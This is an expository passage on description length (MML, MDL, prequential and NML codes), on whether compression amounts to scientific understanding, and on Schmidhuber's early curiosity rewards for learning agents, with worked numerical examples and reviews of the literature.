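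Wallace and Boulton's calculation turns Kemeny's advice into a number. Suppose n readings scatter around their mean with standard deviation σ, and the message rounds the mean to a multiple of b. Halving b takes one more bit. A larger b makes the stated mean less accurate, so every reading has a slightly larger deviation to record. The rounding error is at most b/2 in either direction and its average square is b²/12, which adds about 0.06 n b²/σ² bits over all the readings. The total is smallest when

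b = σ √(12/n)

For 50 readings with a scatter of 2 mm, the best spacing b is 0.98 mm. If the mean could be anywhere in a range of 4.096 m, stating it to the nearest millimetre takes 12 bits, and the rounding adds about 0.75 bits to the readings. Stating it to the nearest 4 mm saves 2 bits on the mean, but the rounding then adds about 12 bits to the readings. Stating it to the nearest quarter of a millimetre takes 2 more bits than the nearest millimetre and saves only 0.7 bits on the readings. The best spacing is about three and a half times the standard error, the usual measure of the uncertainty in a mean, so finer digits would mostly record noise.

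Wallace and Freeman (1987), in *Estimation and Inference by Compact Coding*, extended this reasoning to statistical models in general. In the strict version of their method, sender and receiver agree beforehand on a list of permitted estimates, chosen to make the average message as short as possible over all the data that might arise. Finding the best list is computationally infeasible, so Wallace and Freeman developed an approximation. For a model with one parameter θ, the message length is about

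−log₂ [ h(θ) × √(12/F(θ)) ] − log₂ P(D | θ) + 0.72

In this formula h is the prior density and F is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data distinguish θ from nearby values. The square root is the best rounding interval, so the first term is the number of bits needed to state θ to that precision. The 0.72 bits are the average extra length caused by rounding. For the mean of n readings, F is n/σ², and the interval is again σ√(12/n).

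### Rissanen's price per parameter

In *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, Rissanen (1978) applied description length to time series, which are successive measurements of a changing quantity. A model of a time series has whole-number parameters that fix its structure, such as how many past values it uses, and real-valued parameters that fix how much each past value counts. Ordinary fitting can choose the real-valued parameters, but it nearly always selects a larger structure because more parameters give a closer fit. Rissanen showed that minimising the total description length estimates both kinds of parameter.

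In a large sample of n readings, encoding each real-valued parameter takes about ½ log₂ n bits, plus an amount that does not grow with n. This is because the best rounding interval shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as much data justifies one more binary digit. The ½ log₂ n term is 3.3 bits for 100 readings, 6.6 for 10,000 and 10 for a million. Wallace and Boulton's formulas already contained this term.

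The number of bits needed to state a parameter grows only logarithmically with the number of readings, n, but the bits lost by leaving out a real effect grow in proportion to n. Suppose air resistance shifts a set of heights by a typical 0.5 mm and the measurements scatter by 2 mm. Including the effect saves about 0.045 bits per reading. Over 50 readings it saves just over 2 bits, less than the 12 bits needed to state the parameter. Over 5,000 readings it saves 225 bits, while the parameter now takes about 15. If the method leaves the effect out after 50 readings, this therefore means only that those readings do not yet justify the extra parameter.

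### Fifty readings of a falling body

Suppose an experimenter drops a ball from about 4 m and records its height at 50 evenly spaced moments, to the nearest millimetre. The instrument covers a range of 4.096 m, which allows 4,096 possible readings, so each reading takes 12 bits and the raw record takes 600. Sender and receiver both know the measurement times and the size of the random scatter, 2 mm.

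The law of free fall gives the height as h₀ − ½gt², where h₀ is the starting height, g is the acceleration and t is the time since release. Stating the formula takes perhaps 30 bits, and h₀ and g take 12 bits each. As with the apple in the first section, the rest of the message records only the deviations from the formula. If these follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of σ millimetres, an efficient code records each one to the nearest millimetre in about log₂(4.13σ) bits, or 3.05 bits when σ is 2. The 50 deviations then take 152.5 bits, and the whole message takes about 207.

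The table compares this with two other polynomials, allowing 30 bits for each formula and 12 bits for each parameter.

| Description | Formula | Parameters | Readings | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw record | 0 | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| Straight line | 30 | 24 | 515 | 569 |
| Law of free fall | 30 | 24 | 152.5 | 206.5 |
| Tenth-degree polynomial | 30 | 132 | 144.5 | 306.5 |

The straight line takes no more bits to state than the law of free fall, but it typically misses by about 0.3 m, so each deviation takes over 10 bits. The tenth-degree polynomial fits the data better than the true law because its nine extra coefficients follow some of the random scatter, reducing the typical deviation from 2 mm to about 1.8 mm. This saves about 8 bits on the readings, but the extra coefficients take 108. A polynomial of degree 49 could pass through every point, but even at 12 bits each, its 50 coefficients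 would take 600 bits, as many as the raw record.

The 30 bits for the formula are only a guess, and a different language would give another figure. A large error would not change the result of the comparison with the raw record, since the law of free fall would still give a shorter message if its formula took 400 bits. Twelve bits each may also be too many for the higher coefficients. But even at ½ log₂ 50, or 2.8 bits each, the nine extra coefficients would add 25 bits to the message, three times as many as they save.

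With the code lengths in the table, stating the law takes 54 bits and saves almost 9 bits per reading, so it shortens the message only if there are at least seven readings. With fewer readings, the shortest message is a plain list, even though the body obeys the same law.

### Codes that never state the parameters

The difficulty with a two-part code is choosing L(H), the length of the hypothesis. Once a hypothesis gives the data a probability, there is only one sensible length for L(D | H), but the length of the hypothesis itself depends on the code used to describe it. Grünwald warns that using whatever code seems reasonable risks making the procedure arbitrary. In his early papers, Rissanen recommended the code for hypotheses that minimizes the total length in the worst case, but this required dividing the parameters awkwardly into discrete values. From 1984 he developed one-part codes,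 which encode the data directly without stating the parameters.

A one-part code is designed to encode any data in nearly as few bits as the model in the family that fits those data best. Nobody can choose that model in advance, because identifying it requires the data. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines a code's regret as the number of extra bits it needs compared with the best model in hindsight. *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching* (2023) calls a code universal for a family if its regret grows no faster than the logarithm of the amount of data.

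One way to build such a code is to average the models with prior weights, as Solomonoff does with programs. Another is the normalised maximum likelihood code, which needs no weights. Two tosses of a coin with unknown bias show how it works. If the result is 00, the best coin in hindsight is one that always lands 0, which gives 00 a probability of 1. The same is true of 11 and a coin that always lands 1. For 01 and 10, the best coin is fair and gives each a probability of 1/4. These four numbers add up to 2.5 instead of 1, so the code divides each by 2.5, which gives 00 and 11 a probability of 0.4 each and 01 and 10 a probability of 0.1 each.

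For every result, a code based on these probabilities takes log₂ 2.5, or 1.32, bits more than a code based on the coin bias that best fits that result. No code has a smaller worst-case regret, because shortening the codeword for one result means lengthening the codeword for another. For 1,000 tosses the regret is about 5.3 bits, close to the ½ log₂ 1,000 = 5.0 bits of Rissanen's rule. The unknown bias still makes the message longer, although the message never states the bias and the code requires no assumption about which biases are likely.

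The division requires a total over all the data that might have occurred, and for many models that total is infinite. It is infinite even for bell-shaped data with an unknown mean, because the mean could lie anywhere. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) describes a remedy called a luckiness function, which favours some parameter values over others but need not be a probability distribution. For example, a user can favour means near zero without believing that the mean is near zero. The code is then short if the data fit such a mean and longer if they don't.

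### Coding with a model that is still learning

The prequential code, whose name joins "predictive" and "sequential", encodes each item with a model fitted to the items before it. The receiver has already decoded those items and can fit the same model, so the sender doesn't transmit any parameters. In the first section, the coder that predicted each bit from the previous one worked this way. It used 19 bits for the alternating string, nearly all of them at the beginning, when it had few examples.

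That coder used Laplace's rule, which adds 1 to each count before calculating a probability. Adding ½ instead reduces the total to about 12 bits. Grünwald and Roos note that adding ½ to each count for a coin gives exactly the same code as a Bayesian average with one standard prior. Some addition is necessary because the raw counts would give probability zero to any symbol that had not yet appeared, and no finite codeword could then record its first appearance.

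Prequential coding has become important for neural networks, which may have billions of parameters. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* explains that the normalised maximum likelihood code is impractical for them because it would require finding the best-fitting network for every possible data set. In prequential coding, the sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first batch of data with the network's predictions, both sides train their networks on that batch, and the sender encodes the next batch with the improved predictions. The message length is the sum of the prediction losses, in bits, on each batch just before the network trains on it.

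A prequential message can be much shorter than a two-part one. Suppose a network with 10 million parameters learns from a text of 10 million characters, which takes 80 million bits as a plain file. Suppose also that encoding the text with the network's predictions takes an average of 4 bits per character over the first million characters and 2 bits per character after that. The prequential message is then 22 million bits long. A two-part message that stored each parameter of the trained network in 16 bits would need 160 million bits for the network alone. That is twice the size of the plain file, so by this measure the network would seem to have found no regularity worth stating.

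This also answers the first section's objection to compressing data with a large language model without counting the model's size. A prequential message must include the training program and the network's design, but not the trained parameters, because the receiver reconstructs them. *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching* uses code lengths of this type to compare representations, the features that a trained network extracts from its input. A small predictor uses the features to encode the correct answers one after another, so features that let it learn from fewer examples give a shorter code.

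The length depends on how the network learns as well as on what it can represent. A slow training method gives a longer message even if the final network is the same. A network trained step by step will also usually give different message lengths for different orders of the data, although *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining* (2020) notes that order makes no difference for simple codes based on counts. A prequential message has no separate part containing the law, so a reader who wants a theory has to extract it from the trained model.

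### Three traditions

Solomonoff's method, MML and MDL all measure evidence in bits, but they were designed for different purposes. Solomonoff wanted predictions, so he mixed all the programs that fit the data. Wallace wanted a theory that a scientist could state and use, so MML chooses one hypothesis and its parameters. Rissanen wanted to find the regularity in the data without assuming that any model is true or that any prior describes real beliefs. MDL can therefore use a one-part code to select a family of models, such as all quadratics, without choosing particular parameters.

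In *False Oracles and SMML Estimators*, Wallace (1996) describes MML as Bayesian and as an application of Solomonoff's general approach. Wallace and Dowe (1999) develop this connection in *Minimum Message Length and Kolmogorov Complexity* by treating the two-part message as input to a universal computer. The first part, the theory, sets the computer up as a decoder, and the second part supplies the details of the data that the theory does not determine. The complete message is a program that outputs the data, so it cannot be shorter than the data's Kolmogorov complexity on that computer. It may well be longer, because the shortest program need not divide into a theory and remaining details.

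In this picture, choosing a computer includes choosing a prior, because a theory that needs only a short input on that computer gets a high prior probability. MML users deliberately choose a computer that reflects what is already known about the subject. Solomonoff later took a similar view, treating the choice of computer as a way to supply prior knowledge.

In *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Vitanyi (1999) replaces the user's prior with the universal one. The first part of the message is then as long as the shortest program for the hypothesis. This removes the user's judgement from the formula, but it makes the length incomputable, and the length still depends on an arbitrary choice of computer. Li and Vitanyi had already argued in 1992 that MDL is one of several computable approximations to Solomonoff's method.

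Many users of MDL would reject that description. Grünwald stresses that a code length has a clear meaning whether or not any model in the family is true, because it is the number of bits needed to encode the data. This is useful in science, where researchers often know that all their models are simplifications.

But a clear meaning does not guarantee good predictions. Grünwald and Roos report that unmodified MDL and Bayesian methods can both perform worse than they should when every model in the family is wrong. MDL does not require anyone to believe in a prior, but choosing the code still takes judgement. Someone has to choose which family of models to consider and, where the normalising total is infinite, a luckiness function, and these choices amount to a preference among hypotheses.

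### What it costs to keep only one theory

Wallace and Dowe expected the practical difference between selecting a theory and mixing theories to shrink as data accumulate, because the most probable explanation usually comes to dominate the mixture. The mathematicians Jan Poland and Marcus Hutter studied how long this can take in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* (2005). They proved that the forecasts of a two-part method converge on the true probabilities with probability 1, as long as the true source is among the hypotheses. But the bound on the method's total squared error is far weaker than the bound for a mixture. If the true source takes K bits to state, the two-part bound is proportional to 2^K, compared with K for the mixture.

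One of their examples shows how this happens. It uses 1,024 rules, each of which takes 10 bits to state. The true rule prints ones forever. Each of the others prints a different number of ones, from 0 to 1,022, and then zeros forever. At the start, only one of the 1,024 rules predicts that the next bit is 0, so the mixture gives a 0 a probability of about 0.001. This probability rises as the data eliminate the false rules, but it becomes large only when few rules are left, and the mixture's total squared error is about 0.64.

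A two-part forecaster compares the shortest description of the data followed by a 1 with the shortest description of the data followed by a 0. Both take 10 bits, so it gives the two outcomes equal probability 1,023 times in a row, for a total squared error of about 256. The mixture does better because it accounts for how many rules predict each outcome, while the two-part forecaster uses only the best rule for each. A forecaster that adopts a single rule and predicts from it can do even worse. If it breaks every tie in favour of the rule that changes to 0 next, it will be wrong 1,023 times.

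Poland and Hutter (2006), in *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences*, found the same exponential gap for coin tosses. In their example, the true coin is fair, and the false hypotheses have biases of 1/2 + 1/4, 1/2 + 1/8, 1/2 + 1/16 and so on, approaching 1/2. If each hypothesis takes 20 bits to state, the total squared error of the two-part method exceeds 12,000, while that of the mixture is at most about 7.

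This total is large because tiny errors continue for an extremely long time, and few users would notice them. Poland and Hutter also showed that for coin tosses the expected squared error after n tosses is at most about K/n, which is 0.002 for a 20-bit hypothesis after 10,000 tosses. The example with 1,024 rules is more serious, because its forecasts remain badly wrong until the 1,023rd bit.

The gap also depends on how the false hypotheses are arranged. If parameters with codes of equal length are spread fairly evenly, as they are when parameters are rounded to a fixed number of binary digits, the two-part method's total error is again proportional to K. In Poland and Hutter's simulations with binary fractions, it was at most about K/2. They expected similar results for many common parameter estimation problems, which would include a law like that of free fall. They could not settle the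 case in which the code length of a coin's bias is the length of its shortest program, but they thought convergence might be fast for many biases, though perhaps not for all.

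## Whether a short description is an explanation

Some writers hold that to find a short description of the data is to understand them. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin put this as "comprehension is compression". *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) traces the idea through information theory and machine learning and counts Schmidhuber among its supporters. The idea is older than computers, since the physicist Ernst Mach already thought that laws exist to save scientists work. *Compressibility, Laws of Nature, Initial Conditions and Complexity* (Chibbaro and Vulpiani, 2017) quotes his example of light bending as it passes from air into glass. A physicist can keep one rule about the angles and one number for each pair of materials instead of recording every ray at every angle.

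A related theory in the philosophy of science treats explanation as unification. Michael Friedman argued in 1974 that science increases understanding by reducing the number of independent facts people have to accept without explanation. For example, the theory that gases consist of moving molecules accounts for several gas laws that had seemed unrelated. In 1981 Philip Kitcher proposed counting patterns of argument instead, so that the best theory derives the most conclusions from the fewest patterns.

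Counting laws is awkward because anyone can join two unrelated laws with "and" and call the result one law. Measuring length in bits avoids this problem, since the joined law takes as many bits as the two separate ones. But a description length also covers every digit of every measurement, including those that no law explains.

### Do real measurements compress?

McAllister (2003), in *Algorithmic randomness in empirical data*, denied that laws compress measurements at all. He argued that every reading reflects both the phenomenon under study and many disturbances, such as dirt, friction, vibration and the observer's own habits. Because these disturbances together follow no pattern, he concluded that the data as a whole are incompressible.

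Wheeler (2019) describes McAllister's historical evidence in *Compressibility and the Algorithmic Theory of Laws*. Kepler, Johann Balmer and Max Planck tried to fit formulas to measurements, but none of the formulas reproduces the measurements exactly. Balmer's formula for the wavelengths of light from hydrogen agreed with his data to one part in 40,000. McAllister thought this impressive but did not count it as compression.

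A formula can shorten a record even if it doesn't reproduce it exactly. Suppose a table gives each wavelength to one part in a million, which takes about 20 bits. If Balmer's formula is accurate to one part in 40,000, each measured value is within 25 millionths of the calculated one. That leaves 51 possible values, and specifying the right one takes less than 6 bits, so the formula saves about 14 bits per wavelength. If the formula and its constant take 50 bits, then the formula, constant and corrections together are shorter than the table once there are four wavelengths.

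Charles Twardy, Steve Gardner and David Dowe replied in this way in 2005, using minimum message length. In a passage that Wheeler quotes, they point to dozens and perhaps hundreds of papers that had applied the method to real data, in fields including psychiatry, protein structure, taxonomy and wildfire prediction, and they count each paper as a counterexample. Strictly, a paper is a counterexample only if its model encodes the data in a message shorter than the plain record, but any model that captures a real pattern will achieve this given enough data.

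McAllister (2005), in *Algorithmic Compression of Empirical Data*, responded with two arguments, which Wheeler also quotes. One is that the method saves nothing on an infinite data set, because the list of deviations is infinite too. Wheeler answers that nobody has shown that the universe contains infinite data. A better answer is to measure the saving per reading. Chibbaro and Vulpiani likewise define the complexity of an infinite sequence as the long-run program length per symbol. In the previous section's falling-ball example, the law saves almost 9 bits on every reading, however many there are.

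McAllister also argues that a message with one entry for every data point is only "enumerative" compression, which he thinks differs from the algorithmic kind. But there is no such distinction in Kolmogorov complexity, since a program may contain a list, and Wallace and Dowe had already shown that a two-part message can serve as a program that prints the data.

Raw measurements can be compressible without any law. McAllister himself noted that about 30 percent of measurements begin with the digit 1 and fewer than 5 percent with 9. A code fitted to these frequencies saves about 0.3 bits on each first digit.

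Twardy, Gardner and Dowe are therefore right that noisy data can be compressed. If disturbances follow no pattern, it follows only that the deviations can't be compressed. McAllister is right that a law accounts for just one component of the data and that noise may fill most of the compressed message, as it does for the falling ball. But he is wrong to argue that scientists would gain no information from further measurements if a law compressed the data. Each new reading has its own deviation, helps scientists estimate the law's constants more precisely, and may reveal that the law is wrong.

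### Laws and starting conditions

The physicist Paul Davies wrote in 1995 that the planets' positions are compressible because Newton's laws connect them to the positions and velocities at an earlier time. Wheeler defends a definition based on this idea, in which a law of nature is an algorithm in the best possible compression of all nature's data. But the laws do not supply the starting positions and velocities, which may take a great many bits to specify.

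Chibbaro and Vulpiani illustrate the difficulty with a simple rule: take a number between 0 and 1, double it, drop the whole-number part, and repeat. In binary, each step deletes the first digit after the point, so 0.1101... becomes 0.101... and then 0.01.... The rule is very short, but an error in the starting number doubles at every step, so predicting one step further requires one more digit of that number. For almost all numbers, the digits cannot be compressed. A pendulum's motion is much easier to describe, because its law and its starting angle and speed are enough to reproduce a very long record of it.

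Chibbaro and Vulpiani conclude that the rule is compressible but its typical output is not. But how much space the rule saves depends on how precisely the observer records the output. A list of 1,000 successive numbers, each to 10 binary digits, takes 10,000 bits, although the rule can generate it from the first 1,009 binary digits of the starting number. If the observer records only whether each number is above or below one half, the record is the starting number's binary digits, and the rule saves nothing.

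The same behaviour, known as chaos, usually appears when three bodies attract one another by gravity. Newton's law is just as true of them, but the longer the record of their motion, the more precise the starting values must be.

Starting conditions also contain regularities. Newton noticed that the planets all move around the sun in the same direction, and he attributed this to how the solar system began. Stating a shared direction once takes fewer bits than repeating it for each of many bodies, so the best compression would include this regularity. But physicists do not call it a law, because a planet moving the other way would still obey Newton's equations. A definition of laws by compression therefore needs a further criterion to exclude such facts.

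Wheeler replies to the problem of chaos that a simple system can look complicated from inside. His example is Rule 30, a short instruction for switching cells in a row on or off according to their neighbours. Starting from one cell that is on, it produces a pattern that looks partly random, although the rule and that single cell describe it completely. The universe might be like this. But the description is short only because the first row is simple. If that row were random, the description would have to list it.

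Scientists often accept a law that they cannot use to reproduce a detailed record. The equations of fluid flow fit on one line, but Chibbaro and Vulpiani estimate that a highly turbulent flow has at least 30 trillion variables, far too many to measure at the start. Physicists trust the equations because they correctly predict the flow for a short time, and also its long-run averages and statistical patterns. Wheeler compares such uses of laws to lossy compression, which shrinks a file by discarding some of its detail. The usual formula for a pendulum, for instance, leaves out friction and the effect of wide swings.

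Discarding detail can also improve a theory. *Random thoughts about Complexity, Data and Models* (Hosni and Vulpiani, 2020) gives the example of Lewis Fry Richardson's early equations for weather forecasting, which were correct but included fast waves that have no bearing on the weather. John von Neumann and Jule Charney realised that forecasters needed equations without these waves. Counting bits cannot determine which details to discard, because that depends on what the forecaster wants to know.

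### Kepler and the stenographer

Wilkenfeld (2019), in *Understanding as Compression*, defines human understanding as compression. In his account, one person understands something better than another if she can produce more useful information about it from a shorter accurate description. He recalls a fellow student who memorised an entire logic proof for an exam and would have been lost if he had forgotten one step. A logician remembers the rules and the general strategy, and can work out the steps from them.

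Wilkenfeld accepts that some shortcuts do not bring understanding. A student could use a quick rule to remember a run of similar symbols in the proof and memorise the rest, without understanding the proof any better. He replies that people can rarely use such tricks, so the kinds of compression useful to human minds generally do bring understanding. This reply makes his definition depend on a fact about human memory, and it does not explain why the trick fails to produce understanding when somebody does use it.

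Wilkenfeld also discusses an apparent case of understanding without compression. His six-year-old daughter knows that he came home late because a meeting ran long, but she has no general theory of meetings. He replies that his wife, who has sat through such meetings, can infer more from the same fact and so understands his lateness better. That is plausible, but it leaves open what the daughter's understanding consists in, since she seems to have grasped a cause without compressing anything.

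Queloz and Beckmann's main example is Tycho Brahe's catalogue of planetary positions, which Johannes Kepler reduced to three laws. A stenographer could also shorten the catalogue by abbreviating its recurring terms, but would learn nothing about the planets by doing so.

A supporter of compression can answer part of this objection. If a clerk copied the catalogue into a notation with no repeated words, the stenographer's saving would disappear, while Kepler's laws would still shorten the list of positions. The supporter could therefore count only savings that remain after a change of notation. But the supporter would then need to know which features of a record belong to the planets and which to the notation, and can't learn this from the number of bits saved.

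For Queloz and Beckmann, understanding a subject means having a mental model of how its parts connect and depend on one another. Such a model makes prediction possible, which in turn makes compression possible. Someone who knows that a cold front brings six hours of rain can report a day's weather as the hour the rain began plus any exceptions, instead of 24 hourly entries. They argue that compression results from understanding but is not identical to it, and call it understanding's "representational shadow".

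Queloz and Beckmann apply this to the programs that make .zip files, which shorten a text by finding repeated strings and common symbols. These programs find real patterns, but in the spelling of the text and not in its subject. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that all compression reflects some structure, and that we should ask what the structure belongs to. Their definition still requires compression, since a model counts as understanding only if it helps to predict and compress data. The case of the six-year-old is therefore almost as awkward for them as it is for Wilkenfeld.

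They also offer a reason why people prefer very short theories. Experts have to show others that they know their subject, and teachers have to pass it on in limited time. A theory that takes many pages may predict just as well, but it is harder to teach, and knowledge of it is harder to demonstrate. If this is right, scientists value brevity partly because it helps them communicate, which has nothing to do with whether a theory is true.

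### Equal lengths, different experiments

Causes are a harder test for compression, because two descriptions of the same length can imply different results for the same experiment. Suppose a record covers 1,000 days, half of them stormy, and a barometer reads low on 90 percent of the stormy days and high on 90 percent of the calm ones. Without compression, the record takes 2,000 bits, with one bit per day for the weather and one for the barometer.

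One way to shorten a 1,000-day record of barometer readings and weather is to give each day's reading in 1 bit and then the weather, which takes an average of only 0.47 bits once the reading is known. Another is to give the weather first and then the reading. By symmetry, both messages take about 1,469 bits and use the same 90 percent figure. But they are very different as causal claims. Pushing the needle down by hand should bring a storm on 90 percent of days if the reading causes the weather, and should make no difference if the weather determines the reading.

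Davies seems to have thought more was needed, since he asked for a compression "which expresses the causal linkages involved". Zenil (2013), in *Algorithmic Data Analytics, Small Data Matters and Correlation versus Causation*, associates Shannon's statistical measure of information with correlation and program length with causation. The contrast has some appeal because a program is a procedure that generates the data. But the two barometer descriptions can be written as programs of about the same length, and at most one of them generates the data the way the world does.

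Description length can distinguish the two if the record includes experiments. Suppose someone sets the needle by tossing a coin on each of 100 further days, and the weather matches it on 50 of them. With a code based on the needle controlling the weather, each match takes 0.15 bits and each mismatch 3.3 bits, or about 174 bits in all. With a code based on the needle having no effect, the weather takes 100 bits. By the rule of the previous section, the difference of 74 bits multiplies the odds in favour of the needle having no effect by 2^74.

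This works only if the record states on which days somebody moved the needle. Otherwise the new days would make the correlation look weaker. Chibbaro and Vulpiani make a related point about experiments on refraction. The law of refraction compresses the list of outgoing angles for a reader who already has the incoming ones. It does not compress the incoming angles themselves, which the experimenter may choose in a regular order or at random.

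Two theories of different lengths may describe all past experiments equally briefly but disagree about one that nobody has performed. Choosing the shorter theory would then rely on Occam's razor, which Solomonoff's theorem assumes but does not prove.

### A network that predicted orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a neural network that predicts the motion of planets has also learned the law of gravity. They simulated 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position on solar systems outside its training data.

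The researchers then trained the network further on the true gravitational force at 1 percent of the points on orbits in our solar system and had it estimate the force at the rest. Its estimates were poor. In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, they used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best matched the network's estimates. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass. The program found Newton's law every time from the estimates of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

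The network could compress the orbits very well without having learned the force law, even if its parameters are counted as part of the description. Its 109 million parameters take about 1.7 billion bits at 16 bits each, while the training data, 20 billion coordinates each rounded to one of 7,000 values, take about 255 billion bits. A supporter of compression could fairly reply that a program containing Newton's law would be much shorter than the network, so the network is not the best description.

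A similar test with the board game Othello suggests why good prediction was not enough. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict legal moves and then had one reconstruct the board. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The training task did not require the network to distinguish between positions with the same legal next moves. Similarly, a network trained only on the positions of planets may be able to predict them without representing the force.

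In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure with orbits partly to how the network received its data. The original experiment treated the 7,000 possible values of a coordinate as unrelated symbols, so the network had to learn from scratch which values were close together. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could hardly work out a force that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues gave their networks ordinary continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. These networks learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had done.

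Limiting how much of the past the network could use moved it from Kepler's approach to Newton's. With a long stretch of the orbit as input, the network continued the ellipse, but with only the most recent positions it developed an internal representation of the gravitational force. This makes sense because, over a short interval, the next position can be calculated from the current and previous ones using Newton's laws.

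The result shows that transformers can represent the force, but the conditions were favourable. The orbits were perfect ellipses around a fixed sun, and the researchers chose the restrictions knowing which law they hoped to find. Finding a quantity inside a network is also weaker evidence than passing the earlier test would be because, as Vafa and colleagues point out, a network may contain information it does not use on a new task.

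For a single planet moving in a plane around a fixed sun of known mass, the descriptions based on Kepler's and Newton's laws are about equally long. Kepler's requires the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse and the planet's starting place on it. Newton's requires two coordinates and two components of velocity. Both predict the same positions until something, such as a passing star, disturbs the planet. Only Newton's laws can then be used to calculate its new path. They also cover moons, comets, tides and falling bodies, so they save more bits as the record includes more kinds of motion, but they compress a record of undisturbed orbits little better than Kepler's laws do.

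## Earlier curiosity rewards: error, improvement, information gain and bets

An astronomer who wants to choose between Kepler's laws and Newton's has to observe a disturbed orbit, such as that of a comet that has passed close to Jupiter. In Schmidhuber's theory the controller chooses what to observe, and the difficulty is finding a reward that would lead it to observations like this one. Between 1990 and 1997 Schmidhuber and his colleagues tried four rewards, and each later one was meant to fix a weakness in the one before.

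Many control systems of the time contained a world model, which predicts the results of the system's actions, and their designers often trained it on randomly chosen actions. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) objected that random search wastes time by repeatedly returning to things the model already predicts well or will never predict any better.

### Rewarding error (1990)

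Schmidhuber's 1990 design has two neural networks, a world model and a controller. The world model predicts the next input, including any external reward, from the history of inputs and actions. The controller receives an intrinsic reward proportional to the model's error, so it looks for situations that increase the error while the model learns to reduce it. *Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time* (2022) calls the system adversarial for this reason and counts it as the group's first system to invent questions and answer them.

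Schmidhuber's conference paper *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991) gives the model an extra output that learns to predict the size of the model's own error. The system calculates how a small change in the controller's behaviour would alter this output, and adjusts the controller to raise it. Once the model has learned to predict a situation, the error there falls, the reward falls with it, and the controller moves on, which is the "boredom" in the title.

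Rewarding an agent for prediction error works only if large errors are a sign that its model can still learn. Suppose an agent can look at either of two lamps, one that flashes in a fixed pattern and one that flashes at random. Before each look, its model predicts the probability that the lamp will be on, and the reward is the squared error of that prediction. The model starts at one half for both lamps, which gives a reward of 0.25. If the squared error on the patterned lamp halves with every look, the total reward from that lamp never exceeds 0.5. For the random lamp, one half is already the best possible prediction, so every look brings another 0.25, and 1,000 looks bring 250.

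Researchers now call this the noisy-TV problem, after a television that shows only static. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, explain that prediction error mixes uncertainty that learning can reduce with uncertainty that comes from randomness and never goes away. Schmidhuber points out that errors also persist when the predictor lacks the computing power to learn a pattern, even when the pattern isn't random, so a screen showing the binary digits of pi would attract an agent with a simple statistical model just as strongly as static would.

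Rewarding low prediction error instead of high error creates the opposite problem. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues proposed in 2010 that agents act to keep their prediction errors small. Schmidhuber quotes their own statement of the obvious objection: "I should retire to a dark room and cover my ears." Friston's usual answer is that animals are born expecting light and food, so a dark room would surprise them. That may be true of animals, but then their inborn expectations explain most of their behavior.

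### Rewarding improvement (1991)

The 1991 design pays the controller for reductions in the model's error. It adds a confidence network, which receives the same input as the world model and predicts how far wrong the model will be. After each observation the program trains the model on what happened and trains the confidence network on the error the model made. It then gives the confidence network the same input again and compares its two answers:

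reward = expected error before learning − expected error after learning

The agent now earns a total reward of 0.25 from the patterned lamp, most of it in the first few looks, as the expected error falls from 0.25 to zero. It earns nothing on average from the random lamp, because the expected error there doesn't change. A rise in expected error counts as negative reward, so the agent can't gain reward by letting its model forget the pattern and learn it again.

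The controller used Q-learning, which Chris Watkins had introduced in 1989. A fourth network estimated the total future reward for each action in each state. After every step, the program moved its estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus the estimated value of the best action in the next state, slightly reduced because it lay further in the future. The reward for learning something in a distant place thus gradually raised the estimated value of the actions that led there.

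Schmidhuber also described a version that replaces the confidence network with one that predicts how much the model's output will change through learning. The reward is the absolute value of that prediction. At the random lamp, the model's forecast rises a little each time the lamp is on and falls a little each time it is off. These changes cancel, so the network learns to predict a change of about zero.

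The test took place in an artificial two-dimensional world with 100 states, whose reactions to the agent were partly random and partly deterministic. With the curiosity reward, the model's squared error on the deterministic reactions alone fell up to ten times faster than with random search, because the agent found the states where its model could improve and spent its time there. This is good evidence that the reward can steer a controller away from noise, but weaker evidence of a general advantage. Random search was the only competitor, and the world had exactly the mixture of noise and regularity that the method was designed to handle.

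The roboticist Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and his colleagues later criticised how the 1991 system measures progress. They argued that comparing the error on a situation just before and just after experiencing it works only if the model learns slowly, and that chance can easily distort the comparison. For example, suppose a fast learner sees the random lamp on and raises its forecast from 0.5 to 0.95. Its error on that observation falls from 0.25 to 0.0025, which looks like great progress, but the next flash is no easier to predict.

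Schmidhuber replied that the 1991 system was built to handle such fluctuations, because random changes up and down cancel out and leave no measurable progress. The reply is sound as long as the confidence network averages over many observations. But an agent that has to average must watch the static for a good while before it can conclude there is nothing to learn from it.

Schmidhuber himself named two other weaknesses. Q-learning assumes that the current input contains everything relevant to the next decision, so the agent cannot, for example, remember which boxes it has already opened. Squared error is also a crude measure when outcomes are partly random. If the second lamp were on 90 percent of the time, its exact probability would be worth knowing, and bits would measure that knowledge better than squared error.

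### What an experiment can be expected to teach

Statisticians had been measuring the value of experiments in bits since 1956, when Dennis Lindley applied Shannon's theory to the question. Lindley had in mind experiments whose purpose is knowledge and not some immediate decision. The information gain from an observation is the relative entropy of the probabilities after it to the probabilities before it:

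gain = sum over hypotheses of (new probability) × log₂(new probability / old probability)

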